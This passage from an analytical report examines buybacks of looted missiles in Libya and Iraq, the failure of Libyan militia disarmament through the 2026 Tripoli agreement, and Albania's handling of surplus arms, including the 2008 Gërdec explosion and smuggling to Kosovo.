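A buyback works only if the government offers more than the weapon is worth to its holder, either to keep or to sell to somebody else. For missiles, money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. At the $250 each that American soldiers paid in one Iraqi town in 2003, buying the 3,000 to 12,000 missiles in the British estimate for 2013 would have cost between $750,000 and $3 million. Even at ten times that price, 3,000 missiles would have cost $7.5 million. The harder problem is that a buyer with plenty of money changes how everyone else behaves.

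Buying missiles can raise their price, as Cohen feared. Once people know that a government will pay $1,000 for a missile, nobody will sell one for $500. The higher price helps keep missiles away from poor buyers, but it also makes them more attractive to thieves and dealers. Some of the money may go to the people who looted the depots or to supporters of the old regime. The Libyan government would also have had to make sure it was not paying for missiles from its own badly guarded stores.

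Holders may also wait for a better offer. By late December 2011 newspapers had reported that the Americans wanted to buy missiles, although there was no price yet. A commander who expected the first offer to double within a year had good reason to keep his. The government could try to prevent this with a fixed price and a closing date, but Albania's amnesties show that a deadline achieves little when people expect another one.

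Sellers will hand over their worst weapons first. UN and private specialists examined 499 launch tubes in Libya in 2012 and 2013 and found that about a quarter were damaged beyond use or were just fragments from bombed depots. Buying such tubes at full price would have removed no threat. Paying only for missiles in good condition would require an expert to inspect each one.

Buying working missiles can also be a bad purchase if the buyer ignores the gripstocks. Suppose a militia has ten missiles and two gripstocks, and the government pays a flat price for each missile. The militia can sell eight missiles and still attack an airliner, with two missiles it can fire at the same time. If the government buys the two gripstocks instead, the militia cannot fire any of its ten missiles as designed until it finds another gripstock. It would therefore make sense to pay far more for a gripstock than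 for a missile. Chivers' sources expected to pay for components as well as missiles, but they had not worked out the prices.

The seller can also spend the money on new weapons. The Carnegie Endowment warned that as long as Libya's borders stayed open, militias would use the black market to replace whatever a disarmament programme collected. This is a strong argument against paying for rifles but a weaker one against paying for missiles, because the Americans mainly wanted to protect airliners. A militia that swaps a missile for fifty rifles is less dangerous to airliners, though not to its neighbours. The worst outcome would be a militia selling an old Soviet missile and putting the money towards a modern one.

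### Purchases in Iraq and Afghanistan

The United States had already used a buyback to recover looted missiles in Iraq, where thousands disappeared from depots during the invasion of 2003. The American-led occupation authority collected 317 between May and October of that year, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Iraq's Looted Arms Depots*. In the northern town of Dohuk, one trader bought more than 200 SA-7s from other Iraqis and sold them to the Americans for $250 each.

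He received at least $50,000 from the sale, before deducting whatever he had paid for the missiles. If the 317 include his deliveries, he supplied nearly two-thirds of them. Such a trader is useful to a buyback because he knows who has missiles and can approach people who would never go to a foreign army post. But he could also sell the next 200 to another buyer who offered more.

The purchases did not come close to clearing the country. In November 2004 American military intelligence estimated that 4,000 missiles were still missing. The 317 missiles bought were about 7 per cent of all those bought or still missing, although the programme's final total was probably higher. The Federation of American Scientists' *Missile Watch #3* records that American and Iraqi forces found at least 121 more missiles after October 2006, despite what it calls a million-dollar buyback. At the Dohuk price, a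 million dollars would have bought 4,000 missiles. The authorities seem to have recovered only several hundred, so either they paid much more elsewhere or they could not find enough people willing to sell.

Iraqi insurgents wanted the missiles because American aircraft flew over them every day. Libya's militias faced no such enemy after October 2011, which should have made them more willing to sell. But Iraq had an occupying army with collection points around the country, while a Libyan seller would have had to deal with a weak government that might later become his opponent.

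Eurasia Review's *An Arms Buyback For Libya?* mentions the other precedent, the American attempt to buy back Stingers in Afghanistan. The United States had supplied these modern shoulder-fired missiles to the mujahideen, the guerrillas who fought the Soviet army in the 1980s. Cohen cites a spokesperson for the Federation of American Scientists who considered buybacks very important in recovering hundreds of missiles from Afghanistan and Iraq. In Afghanistan, the Americans could compare the missiles they bought with their records of what they had delivered, but they had no such records for Libya. Stingers were also far more capable than Qaddafi's old missiles, which justified a higher price for each one.

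### The Benghazi attack

On 11 September 2012 armed militias attacked the American diplomatic mission in Benghazi and a nearby CIA base, killing the ambassador, Christopher Stevens, and three other Americans. The attack exposed a secret part of the missile search. Fox News reported that the CIA officers at the base had been looking for missiles, among other tasks, as part of the State Department's wider public effort. According to Emirates 24/7, there were nearly two dozen officers.

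One of the dead, the former Navy SEAL Glen Doherty, had told ABC News a month earlier that he went into the field to track down and destroy missiles. ABC's report, reproduced in Feral Jundi's *Libya* (2012), describes him as a State Department contractor, but Emirates 24/7 says that he and Tyrone Woods, another former SEAL who died, worked for the CIA. It is not clear how many missiles the CIA found, or whether the State Department's 5,000 includes them.

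After the attack, the CIA withdrew its team from Benghazi. Former officers call the decision overly cautious in the Los Angeles Times' *CIA's exit from Benghazi, Libya, draws criticism from ex-officers* (2012). The withdrawal left the United States without its own searchers in the part of Libya where the looting had begun and Islamist groups were strong. If it followed the pattern the same officers described in Syria, the United States then had to rely more on informants and other countries' intelligence services.

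The attack did not end the whole programme or cause most of its problems. The inventory had stalled in early 2012, and the total for recovered missiles had stopped rising even earlier. Work continued in the west. Sterling's contract ran into 2013, and FSD's *Libya*, the Swiss foundation's own account, describes operations from Tripoli in 2013 and 2014 that included managing weapons stocks in the towns of Hun and Waddan.

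### The Stinger rumour

The secrecy in Benghazi encouraged a story that Stevens had been there to buy back American Stingers, which the State Department had supposedly given to groups linked to al-Qaeda. In a later version, Stingers from the same supply reached the Taliban, who fired one at an American helicopter in Afghanistan. The Small Arms Survey investigated and found no evidence for either version. Both rely entirely on anonymous sources, and nobody has produced a photograph or video of a Stinger in Libya, although Libyan fighters constantly photographed their other missiles. The United States also tightly controls its Stinger exports and publicly opposed giving shoulder-fired missiles to Syrian rebels.

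The rumour drew on real events. The CIA was looking for missiles in Benghazi. Salon's *US-approved weapons wound up with Libyan militants* (2012) summarises a New York Times report that the United States had approved Qatari arms shipments to Libyan rebels, and that some of these arms went to Islamist militants. But there is no sign that the shipments contained Stingers.

### Recoveries after 2012

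Little public information exists about later recoveries in Libya. The only precise count is of 499 launch tubes that specialists examined in 2012 and 2013. Some of these may already be included in the earlier total, and about 375 were undamaged.

The State Department now reports that it has removed more than 43,000 at-risk missiles worldwide since 2006. This total includes anti-tank missiles and does not list Libya separately, so it does not show how many more the Americans recovered there. The UK had hoped that a national disarmament programme would bring the militias' missiles back under government control, but the fighting of 2014 split Libya between rival authorities.

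Outsiders soon had to ask the militias what weapons they had. In August 2015 Timothy Michetti, who traced weapons for a London-based company, went to the desert town of Sabha because he suspected that local fighters had some of the missing missiles. According to OODA Loop's *Has ISIS Acquired Qaddafi's Deadly Shoulder-Held Missiles?* (2016), a militia there agreed to show him its most prized weapons.

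## Why Libya's militias kept their other weapons

Libya never ran a national campaign comparable to Albania's to collect rifles, mortars and heavy weapons. The best-known attempt lasted one day in September 2012, when the army counted about 730 light weapons in Benghazi. Unlike Albania's police, who dealt mostly with households, Libya's government faced armed groups, many of which it paid and relied on for security.

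### What a militia gained by staying armed

Most of the militias had formed during the eight-month war against Qaddafi, and others appeared after it ended, according to CBS News' *Hundreds of Libyans hand over their weapons*. The interim government had a weak army and police, so it relied on militias to keep order and put many of them on the state payroll. Two large bodies absorbed them, the Supreme Security Committee under the interior ministry and the Libya Shield under the army's chief of staff. Their members officially worked for the state but generally kept their own commanders and weapons. The state was paying them to be an armed force, so a group that disarmed would have weakened its claim to the money.

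Weapons also helped militias get things the government had not offered. In May 2012, gunmen demanding payment attacked the prime minister's office in Tripoli. Fourteen years later, a commander still needed weapons to be useful to Prime Minister Abdul Hamid Dbeibah. Dbeibah wanted control of Zawiya, a western city with rival militias and the country's only operating refinery, so in August 2026 he promoted a militia commander, Mahmoud Ben Rajab, according to Africa Intelligence's *Dbeibeh reshuffles forces in bid to seize control of Zawiya* (2026).

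Fear of rivals was probably harder to overcome than the loss of pay. To see why, suppose a commander has ten rivals and scores his possible outcomes from 0 to 10.

| | All ten rivals disarm | At least one rival stays armed |
|---|---|---|
| He disarms | 10 | 0 |
| He keeps his weapons | 6 | 6 |

The commander would like everyone to disarm, but he should disarm only if he thinks there is more than a 60 per cent chance that all ten rivals will too. If they decide independently, he has to be about 95 per cent sure of each one. If a state salary raises the value of keeping his weapons from 6 to 8, he has to be about 98 per cent sure of each one. A country with many militias can therefore stay armed even if every commander would prefer peace, and paying militias makes this more likely.

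### Registering and paying fighters

The government tried to draw fighters away from the militias one by one. A Warriors' Affairs Commission registered well over 100,000 people as former fighters and offered them training, study or a place in the security forces. The promise of benefits attracted many people who had done little or no fighting. Registration did not cover weapons, so it gave the government no inventory of what the militias held.

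In early 2012 the government also paid former fighters cash for having fought, without requiring them to hand in any weapons. It stopped in April after finding that many people on the lists were not entitled to the money.

CBS News reports that in other schemes the government offered jobs in exchange for weapons and also offered to buy guns, with few results. Jobs had little appeal to militiamen who already drew state salaries. A buyback might have worked better for rifles that people kept at home, but no Libyan force could threaten to seize the weapons of militias that refused to sell.

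### The hand-over days of 2012

In August 2012 the army appealed for weapons on a private television station, Libya al-Hurra. The collection was due to start on 16 September, but the government postponed it because of a new public holiday. In the meantime militiamen killed the American ambassador in Benghazi, and thousands of residents marched against the militias and stormed two of their compounds. The government told all militias to disband or accept the army's authority. On 29 September people queued in the main squares of Benghazi and Tripoli to hand over their weapons.

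In Benghazi more than 800 people came to the main collection point. An organiser spoke of over 600 "different types of arms", but he must have meant individual weapons. AFP's *Libyans surrender hundreds of weapons to army* (2012) gives the army's tally as about 730 light weapons, 200 hand grenades, 100 mines and 20,000 pieces of ammunition. In Tripoli at least 200 former fighters took part. Most people there brought assault rifles, but the organisers also received two tanks and six heat-seeking missiles. The National's *Farewell to arms* mentions further collections in the western towns of Zintan and Yefren.

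These were good results for a single day. The UN scheme in Gramsh, Albania, took about a month to collect as many weapons. But the Libyan government had estimated that more than 200,000 Libyans were armed. Even if each had only one weapon, the 730 collected in Benghazi were less than 0.4 per cent of the total. The organisers planned to repeat the event in other cities, but it never grew into a national programme.

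In *Tanks, RPGs and anti-aircraft guns surrendered as Tripoli weapons handover begins*, Grant (2012) thought people's confidence in the army mattered more than the prize draw, which offered two cars, some televisions and some iPads. An engineer told Grant that he trusted the army because it belonged to the new government. Moussa Omr, who had fought against Qaddafi and brought his wife and son to the Benghazi collection, told reporters that he knew the soldiers from the front line and no longer needed a weapon because the militias had left the city.

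This confidence did not last, and not everyone shared it even then. The evening before, Islamists protesting against the disbanding of Ansar al-Sharia, the group suspected of the attack on the Americans, had thrown grenades at an Interior Ministry building in Benghazi. AFP noted that many Libyans were keeping their weapons because they did not feel safe. Ansar al-Sharia recovered enough to capture an army base in the city in 2014.

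The collection also did not settle what would happen to the brigades. Many members of Libya's Congress wanted to break them up and recruit the fighters individually, but some brigades expected to join the army as complete units. Fighters who join individually have to obey new officers, while the commander of a brigade that joins whole keeps his men and can take their weapons out again when he disagrees with the government. Libya ended up mostly with brigades that had joined whole.

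A member of the Zawiya brigade told Grant that his city had already handed over the vast majority of its weapons. In May 2026, rival coalitions fought with heavy weapons in residential districts of Zawiya, killing at least 13 people and forcing the refinery to suspend operations, according to a report by the Secretary-General to the Security Council (United Nations, 2026). The brigade member's claim may have been true in 2012, since the city had fourteen years to rearm, but if so, the hand-over had no lasting effect.

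### The wars of 2014 and 2019

In November 2013, militiamen from the city of Misrata killed more than 40 people at a protest in Tripoli against militias. Public anger forced the Misratan brigades out of the capital, but they took their weapons home and returned the next summer to fight for Tripoli's airport. By then Khalifa Haftar, a former general, was fighting Islamist militias in Benghazi. The country split between rival governments in the east and west. Any militia that had disarmed in 2012 would have faced this war without weapons.

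In December 2015, the UN brokered a political agreement that called for armed groups to leave the cities and for a new unity government to disarm and integrate them. But when that government reached Tripoli in March 2016, it had no army to protect it. It had to rely on the capital's militias to stay in office, so it could hardly disarm them.

In April 2019 Haftar's Libyan National Army attacked Tripoli, ten days before a UN conference meant to set a path to elections. Militias from across the west, some of them old enemies, joined forces to defend the capital. Foreign governments armed both sides. The attack gave commanders a recent reason not to disarm during peace talks, and the war left them with more weapons than before.

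The ceasefire of October 2020 required front-line units to return to their camps and foreign fighters to leave within three months. It also assigned a joint military commission to classify the armed groups so it could decide which to integrate and which to dismantle. The ceasefire has prevented another major war, but some foreign fighters stayed and the militias kept adding to their weapons stocks.

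Since then mediators have mostly tried to stop militias from fighting one another. In 2025 they eased a confrontation in Tripoli between Dbeibah's government and the Deterrence Apparatus, a powerful armed force. Arab News' *UN urges Libya’s leaders to quit stalling and disrupting political road map* credits Türkiye, among others, with the mediation. The truce still held in July 2026, according to the United Nations, although smaller clashes continued around the capital. After the violence in Zawiya, the army's chief of staff in Tripoli set up a security committee and sent a joint force to the coast road, according to Libya Security Monitor's *Tetteh briefs UNSC on Libya security situation* (2026). Such arrangements save lives and are much easier to negotiate than disarmament, because no militia has to give up its weapons.

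### The Tripoli agreement of 30 August 2026

On 30 August 2026, representatives of Dbeibah's Government of National Unity and Haftar's Libyan National Army signed an agreement to hold elections within 24 months. They had negotiated it in eight meetings in Rome and Tunis since April. Each side chose four delegates, including two from the legislative chamber closest to it, so the two camps with armed forces decided who took part in the negotiations.

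*Agreement of the Parties Participating in the “Smaller Convening”* (2026), published by the UN mission in Libya (UNSMIL), covers the electoral commission, the election laws and the timetable. It allows soldiers to vote and to stand for president. It provides for elections under a single executive and "unified national institutions", but has no article on militias or their weapons. If the parties cannot meet the deadline, they promise only to work with the UN on another way to reach elections.

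Leaving out disarmament probably made the agreement possible. Both signatories depend on armed supporters, and to include it they would have had to settle whose men would disarm first. They had also been discussing how to share power. allAfrica's *Libya's Elite Pact* (2026) describes a deal in mid-June that would in effect create two executives. Middle East Online's *Libya sets 2027 election goal as Washington presses for national unity* reports that an American plan from the same period would have put Haftar's son Saddam at the head of a presidential council, kept Dbeibah as prime minister and given someone close to him a national security post.

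The two armies have made some progress towards working together. In April their units trained under a shared command in an American-led exercise in Sirte. Their chiefs of staff met there in July and agreed to coordinate more closely. On 8 September the UN Security Council (2026) welcomed the agreement and noted the importance of unifying the military and security institutions, but did not mention collecting weapons.

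The eastern House of Representatives approved the agreement, but the High Council of State in Tripoli rejected it, arguing that changes to the election rules had to go through the established constitutional procedures. The signatories had planned to seek approval through a broad national body and the Security Council if the chambers did not endorse the text within a month. In mid-September, Africa Confidential's *Under pressure, rivals agree an elite pact for unity* (2026) gave the deal at least half a chance of success.

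Meanwhile, both sides kept looking for armed allies. In southern Libya, rebels calling themselves the Southern Liberation Operations Room had been attacking Haftar's army since April. By October, Dbeibah's deputy defence minister wanted to bring the men of a rebel leader, Mohamed Wardougou, into a joint force to reduce the Haftar family's influence in the region, according to Africa Intelligence's *Tripoli draws up plan to counter Haftar clan in the south* (2026). In November, Russian vessels were attacked at the Benghazi naval base. On 5 December, Saddam Haftar, now his father's deputy commander, said stability depended on a single executive, a unified military and international guarantees against another such attack, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *East Libya Authorities Seek Int’l Guarantees to Prevent Another Benghazi Attack* (2026).

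### The danger to Niger and Chad

Hassane Koné of the Institute for Security Studies, an African research organisation, argues in *Libya's Arsenals Are a Blind Spot in the Tripoli Agreement* (allAfrica, 2026) that the agreement could create a new problem for Libya's southern neighbours if it succeeds. To form a unified army, the government would have to disband militias and take in their fighters. Unless someone also secures the militias' stocks, the surplus could go to traffickers across the nearly 1,400 kilometres of border that Libya shares with Niger and Chad. Rebuilding the state could therefore spread weapons, as its collapse did in 2011 when looters got into the depots.

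Koné has no count of the militias' weapons, and his direct evidence is mainly interviews with two community leaders, one from Niger and one from Mali. But the incentive he describes is easy to see. If a militia has 300 men and 1,000 rifles, and the army accepts any fighter who arrives with a rifle, the commander can send all 300 men and sell the other 700 rifles. If he knows a year in advance that his unit will disband, he also has time to find a buyer.

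Koné proposes recording the weapons before the army takes in the men. The UN mission would get a disarmament mandate and spend up to six months designing a process to collect, mark and register the militias' weapons. Fighters could join the unified army only after their group had completed the process. In the example, an inspector who had already recorded 1,000 rifles would know that 700 were missing. Koné also wants Algeria, Niger and Chad to share intelligence and jointly patrol their borders.

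### Disarmament or politics first

Koné wants the UN and the African Union to deal with the weapons without waiting for a political settlement. Libya's recent history gives him some support. Armed groups that disliked the political process were able to wreck it in 2014 and 2019, and the loser of the next presidential election could do the same. Waiting also lets the stocks grow. At the 2012 hand-over, a young mechanic still holding his rifle told AFP that people had to take the first step themselves to achieve security.

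The case for settling politics first is that a commander must trust whoever takes his weapons. People who gave up rifles in 2012 thought the army belonged to all Libyans. In 2026 there are two armies, and a Zawiya militia that opposes Dbeibah would be arming its enemy if it gave its mortars to his army. The UN's process leans towards politics first. Libyans in its security discussions, which ended in June, recommended unifying the forces gradually through confidence-building measures and closer coordination. Albania also followed this order, holding elections a few months after the looting and adopting its collection law a year later.

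The politics-first view is more convincing about full disarmament. No outsider is willing to disarm the militias by force, and large groups did not give up their weapons under any of the Libyan schemes while their rivals kept theirs. But this does not justify leaving weapons out of the political talks altogether. Registration is a much smaller concession for a commander than disarmament, because he keeps his weapons until the army takes in his men.

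A commander may still refuse to register his weapons, or hide the best ones, because an inventory would be very useful to his rivals. A UN team that kept the records confidential could reduce this fear. The government could also tie pay to registration. By July 2026 about 1.7 million Libyan public employees, roughly three-quarters of the total, were in a new electronic salary system. If the government used it to pay militiamen directly, and only those whose units had registered their weapons, commanders would lose some control over their men and have a reason to cooperate. But Dbeibah and Haftar would have to apply the rule to their own supporters, and each would want the other to go first.

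There is little time to arrange this before the elections. Koné thinks registration could start before the end of 2027, which might leave only eight months until the deadline in August 2028.

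## What happened to the weapons that were recovered

Albania's police passed the rifles they collected from villagers to the army, whose depots looters had emptied a few years earlier. The rifles no longer endangered the villagers' families, but they still worked, so the army had to guard, sell or destroy them. Guards could desert again, as many had in 1997, and buyers could pass the rifles on to more dangerous people. Ammunition was even harder to deal with, because it could explode in storage or while workers were taking it apart.

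The recovered ammunition also joined a much larger stockpile. After communism fell, the army had an estimated 185,000 tonnes of ammunition in 1,300 depots, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Durdaj and Others v. Albania* (2023). The 118 million rounds that the state had collected by 2005 would weigh about 1,900 tonnes, or 1 per cent of that stockpile. What happened to them therefore depended on what Albania did with its whole surplus.

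### Albania's policy and MEICO

In 2003 Albania had no settled policy on surrendered weapons. Major Sokrat Papadima of the Ministry of Defence told Faltas and Paes that the government had made contradictory statements and signed contradictory agreements about whether to keep, sell or destroy them. It also had no clear rule for deciding which weapons were surplus, and the army was reorganising. Papadima was certain that unstable ammunition had to be destroyed as soon as possible, but this was slow and expensive.

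The Albanian army tried to sell whatever it did not need and scrapped what nobody would buy. Todi Grazhdani, who had led the police collection, thought destruction was the easiest solution, but he said most Albanians opposed destroying national property that could earn money. The government destroyed far fewer weapons once foreigners stopped pressing it to do so.

The sales went through the Military Export Import Company (MEICO), a state-controlled company founded in 1992. A committee set minimum prices, and MEICO kept 10 per cent of the proceeds, so it earned more from selling a working rifle than from selling the same rifle as scrap. Under its general export licence, it did not need approval for each sale as long as it avoided the embargoed destinations on a foreign ministry list. Such a list can prevent direct sales to a country under embargo, but not sales to dealers who will resell the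 weapons there.

Papadima said that MEICO had received 150,000 small arms and light weapons and 3,000 artillery pieces. He did not say when it received them or how many had come from the public. Many were probably army surplus that looters had never taken. If all of them were recovered weapons, MEICO would have received most of what the state had collected by then.

It is impossible to tell what happened to the weapons after the police handed them over, because no independent monitor followed them. The ministry's register of serial numbers could reveal theft only if someone compared it with the weapons the army later sold, destroyed or still held. Faltas and Paes found no evidence of theft, but they thought the UN project would have been more successful if the government had committed to destroying everything it collected.

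They also doubted that the weapons would sell. Quality varied so much that a buyer acceptable under European and UN rules was very unlikely to want them. Officials could not tell from the ministry's accounts what storage cost, so they could not work out how much they were losing while they waited for a buyer.

### The American ammunition contract

In January 2007 the US Army awarded AEY, a small American company with a 21-year-old president, a $300 million contract to supply ammunition to Afghan forces. AEY bought from stockpiles in Albania and other former Warsaw Pact countries, and MEICO supplied the Albanian ammunition.

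The House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Examination of AEY Contracts with the U.S. Government* (2009) records that much of the ammunition was Chinese-made, which American rules barred, and that some was unusable. The contract's loose terms let AEY deliver rounds more than 60 years old. The Army paid over $60 million before it cancelled the contract, and in June 2008 prosecutors indicted AEY and its top officials on 71 counts of fraud and related charges.

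The committee's chairman, Henry Waxman, also said that Albania's president had flown to Iraq in 2007 and offered to donate the stockpile to the American commander, General David Petraeus. Waxman concluded that the Army had agreed to pay $300 million for ammunition it could have got for free. This exaggerates the saving, because AEY also bought ammunition in other countries and someone would still have had to transport the donated stock to Afghanistan. The offer suggests that Albania's leaders had come to see the stockpile as a burden.

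The Defense Department never checked the State Department's watch list of potential arms traffickers, which included AEY, its subcontractor, the subcontractor's own subcontractor and the head of MEICO.

### The explosion at Gërdec

MEICO's other large deal of 2007 was for scrap. In April the defence minister, Fatmir Mediu, ordered the army to supply 140 million brass-cased cartridges for dismantling. The buyer was another American firm, Southern Ammunition Company (SAC), which gave the dismantling work to an Albanian company, Albademil. SAC had made its offer on 27 December 2006. Investigators found that by the next day the minister had approved it and Albademil's owners had set up their company.

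The work took place in a former tank factory at Gërdec, 15 kilometres west of Tirana and close to homes and public roads. The site had no licence to store or dismantle ammunition. Three state factories that did this work were still operating.

At first Albademil dismantled only cartridges, with machinery and three American experts on hand. The workers and experts put out the fires that started. Then, on 28 December 2007, MEICO signed a second contract for shells of between 20 and 152 millimetres, although SAC had experience only with cartridges. Large shells are far more dangerous to take apart, because they can contain a fuse and a high-explosive filling as well as kilograms of propellant, the powder that fires them. This phase had neither the American experts nor suitable machinery. One worker testified that the only equipment he saw for dismantling shells was a cement block.

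Albademil hired whole families, paid them by the quantity they dismantled, and set high daily quotas. At least ten workers aged 14 to 17 later testified, and witnesses described children of eight or nine helping their parents. Nobody had trained the workers or stopped them from carrying matches and lighters.

Shells also arrived faster than the families could handle them safely. Lorries brought more than 460 tonnes in three days. By 15 March 2008 the site held about 1,070 tonnes of gunpowder, with plastic bags of propellant in a line down the middle and shells along the walls. Around midday, propellant on a pushcart caught fire. The fire spread to other bags and to wooden ammunition boxes, the workers could not put it out, and the shells exploded.

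The explosions continued for several hours, killing 26 people and injuring about 300. The dead included Erison Durdaj, a seven-year-old who had gone with his cousin to take lunch to an aunt at the site. Claims Journal (2013) reports that the blast destroyed or damaged 5,500 houses and that Tirana's airport closed because unexploded munitions had landed near it. It also repeats a finding that a lit cigarette started the fire, but the American specialists who examined the site did not establish what ignited the powder. Heat, friction or static electricity could also have ignited it.

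The desire to earn money from the stockpile explains much of the disaster. MEICO's head had recommended SAC's offer to the minister by stressing the financial advantages for the state, and piecework encouraged families to hurry. Supervision was also confused. The government had made the armed forces responsible for it, but the minister later gave the job to MEICO, which was selling the ammunition. Five munitions experts who studied the case could not determine who was supposed to check safety.

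In 2012 a Tirana court convicted 19 people. It sentenced MEICO's head to 18 years in prison. An appeals court reduced this to ten, and he won conditional release in 2014. In a separate case, according to Exit, another appeals court held the Ministry of Defence responsible for the explosion, upholding a ruling that had also blamed MEICO and Albademil.

The case against Mediu stopped in 2009, when he won re-election to parliament and the Supreme Court ruled that his immunity protected him. The Durdaj family got it reopened in 2021. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights found that Albania had failed the victims by delaying his prosecution and giving them no effective part in the main trial. Albania paid them €170,000, according to the Council of Europe's *Communication from Albania concerning the case of Durdaj and Others v. Albania* (2024).

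Mediu is still on trial for abuse of office. In November 2026, after the first defence witness testified, he said the evidence proved that he had not chosen the site (24 Orë's *Gërdeci, dëshmon ish-zëvendësshefi i Shtabit Agim Lala, Mediu*). On 2 December he missed a hearing, and the court warned him not to drag out the case (Abc News' *Gërdeci”, Mediu merr mungesë pa arsye*).

### How Albania destroyed the rest

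Albania had a safer method available throughout. In a project that Canada led for NATO, the state factories at Mjekës and Poliçan destroyed 105 million cartridges, two million hand grenades and 130,000 mortar rounds, according to NATO (2007). The work ran from December 2002 to October 2007, though NATO (2003) had expected it to finish by December 2006, at an estimated cost of €6.4 million. By comparison, MEICO's first contract for Gërdec ran for only five months, and the minister's order behind it covered 140 million cartridges.

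In December 2007 the United States and Albania finished destroying the largest surplus munitions, including naval mines, torpedoes and aircraft bombs. Most had been at a dozen sites, usually close to homes and schools (Tirana Times' *U.S. and Albania cooperate to destroy munitions*).

After Gërdec the government made disposal a much bigger programme, with foreign money and technical help. GICHD gives the tonnages.

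| Period | Ammunition disposed of (tonnes) |
|---|---|
| 2002–08 | 75,000 |
| 2009 | 6,540 |
| 2010 | 20,653 |
| 2011 | 26,613 |
| 2012 | 25,498 |
| 2013 | 12,169 |
| 2014 | 3,527 |

The work slowed in the year after the explosion, but by 2011 it had reached about two and a half times the average pace of 2002 to 2008. The total of 170,000 tonnes is 92 per cent of the original stockpile estimate, but it is approximate. "Disposal" may include ammunition that MEICO sold. The six figures from 2009 onwards also add up to exactly 95,000 tonnes, which suggests that at least one of them, probably the last, was a target rather than a measurement.

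The faster programme was also much safer than the work at Gërdec. GICHD lists two explosions at Albanian munitions sites between 2009 and 2021, at Poliçan and Skrapar, and each killed one person.

In October 2016 the army also began scrapping 2,199 guns at the factory in Gramsh, destroying 100 on the first day, according to SEESAC (2016). That December the Ministry of Defence held a ceremony to mark the end of a project to destroy hazardous military chemicals. The last 160 tonnes, two ingredients of napalm, were about to leave for France (OSCE Presence in Albania (2016)).

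The ammunition announcement seems to have come the following year. According to Fox News' *Albania completes destruction of pre-NATO ammunition*, Defence Minister Olta Xhacka said the army had destroyed the last of the rounds that became obsolete when Albania joined NATO in 2009. Only about 600,000 detonating capsules remained. The report gives a total of 26,000 tons of ammunition and more than 100,000 small weapons. The tonnage is far below GICHD's figure and may cover only small-arms ammunition, of which the ministry destroyed about 24,000 tons between 2012 and 2016.

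### Libya and the second loss at Benghazi

The joint teams of 2011 disabled missiles in Libya's bunkers, so those missiles would not work if anyone looted them again. But the rifles and the few missiles that people surrendered in September 2012 went to the Libyan army intact, and the army had to protect them in a country full of stronger armed groups.

In 2014 Ansar al-Sharia captured a military base in Benghazi and posted pictures of the missile launch tubes it had seized there. Other Islamist groups posted similar pictures that year. The Small Arms Survey thinks the missiles probably came from Qaddafi's stocks, but the pictures show no markings, so somebody could have smuggled them in from another country.

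The pictures also cannot show whether the army had recovered the Benghazi tubes after the looting of 2011 or had held them all along. In either case, destroying them would have kept them from Ansar al-Sharia. The group may also have taken other weapons, including any that the Benghazi residents who marched to drive it out had handed in during 2012 and the army still kept at the base.

### Storing, selling or destroying

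Storing recovered weapons is the quickest option at first and the only one that leaves the army with weapons it can use, but the risk of losing them again adds up over time. If a depot has a 5 per cent chance each year of falling to looters or an armed group, it has a 40 per cent chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of falling at least once in ten years. Halving the yearly risk with better guards and fences still leaves a 22 per cent chance over ten years.

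Securing depots is also expensive. SEESAC's *Security of the armament and ammunition storage in Albania significantly improved* (2016) gives the cost of upgrading one army storage site, at Qafe Molla, as $239,000. At that price, upgrading a tenth of Albania's 1,300 depots would have cost about $31 million. By getting rid of most of its ammunition, the army reduced the number of depots it had to protect.

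Selling weapons can bring in money, but it keeps them in use and leaves the seller with little control over who eventually gets them. The hope of a sale also delays destruction. This delay might be worthwhile for modern weapons with a known buyer, but it made little sense for ageing ammunition that became more dangerous each year and that Albania's president was willing to give away.

Destroying recovered weapons is the only way to rule out a second theft. Rifles are simple to destroy, but the work takes time. At Gramsh's initial rate of 100 a day, scrapping the 150,000 weapons that MEICO received would have taken 1,500 working days, or about six years. Destroying ammunition requires proper factories and trained workers, and a government that tries to do it quickly and at a profit risks an explosion like the one at Gërdec.

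An army that expects to lose its bases can disable weapons first and destroy them later, as the teams in Libya did with hammers. This works for missiles and rifles but not for stacks of old shells. If Libya ever merges its militias into one army, it would be safer to disable their surplus weapons at the collection points than to move them to a base that another group could capture.

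## Smuggling out of Albania and Libya

Most of the weapons looted in Albania were never recovered, and many were smuggled abroad, mainly to ethnic Albanian fighters in Kosovo and Macedonia and later to criminals. Libya's weapons went to rebels and Islamist groups across the Sahel, the dry belt of Africa south of the Sahara, and a few of its missiles reached Lebanon. The evidence about Albania comes mostly from officials, police and journalists, who could seldom trace a gun to a particular depot. In Libya's case, investigators have compared the markings on weapons found in different countries, which provides stronger evidence but for far fewer weapons.

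### Kosovo in 1998 and 1999

War broke out in Kosovo the year after the looting. The Kosovo Liberation Army (KLA), an ethnic Albanian guerrilla force, needed rifles to fight Yugoslav troops, and many households across the border in Albania had spare ones.

Nobody counted the guns smuggled out of Albania. The largest estimate, Mugumya's 200,000 for Kosovo and Macedonia together, is higher than the roughly 170,000 looted weapons that could have left the country by late 2003.

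IWPR's *Armed to the Teeth* (2005), an investigation of the situation in late 2003 by a charity that supports journalists in conflict areas, cites a Small Arms Survey estimate of 330,000 to 460,000 small arms and light weapons in Kosovo, about 300,000 of them unlicensed. Even if all 170,000 of Albania's missing weapons had gone to Kosovo and stayed there, they would have made up at most about half of that stock. The rest must have come from elsewhere. One obvious source was the Yugoslav army, since people stole or bought its guns and it gave others to paramilitaries.

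IWPR reported that a large proportion of the weapons surrendered or seized in Kosovo had come from Albania's depots. NATO-led peacekeepers received more than 6,000 firearms from the KLA by October 1999 and had seized about 18,000 weapons by late 2003. UN police had confiscated another 3,361 by February 2003. If none of these totals overlap, the authorities had collected some 27,000 weapons, fewer than a tenth of the unlicensed weapons in Kosovo. The KLA had 20,000 members, so it handed over fewer than one firearm for every three members and had probably hidden or passed on many more.

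The authorities could rarely prove where one of these guns had come from. Albania's depots had held many Chinese weapons, so a Chinese Kalashnikov found in Kosovo suggested an Albanian source. Proving it would have required matching the gun's serial number to a depot's records. The serial numbers that Albania's Ministry of Defence registered after 1997 did not help, because they belonged to weapons people had handed in.

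A safe estimate is therefore that tens of thousands of weapons went to Kosovo, and the total may have exceeded 100,000. Some traffic continued after the war. One night in August 2003, peacekeepers found three tonnes of ammunition in two unattended boats on the river Drini, on the Albanian border. They could not tell who had packed it or where it was going.

### Macedonia in 2001

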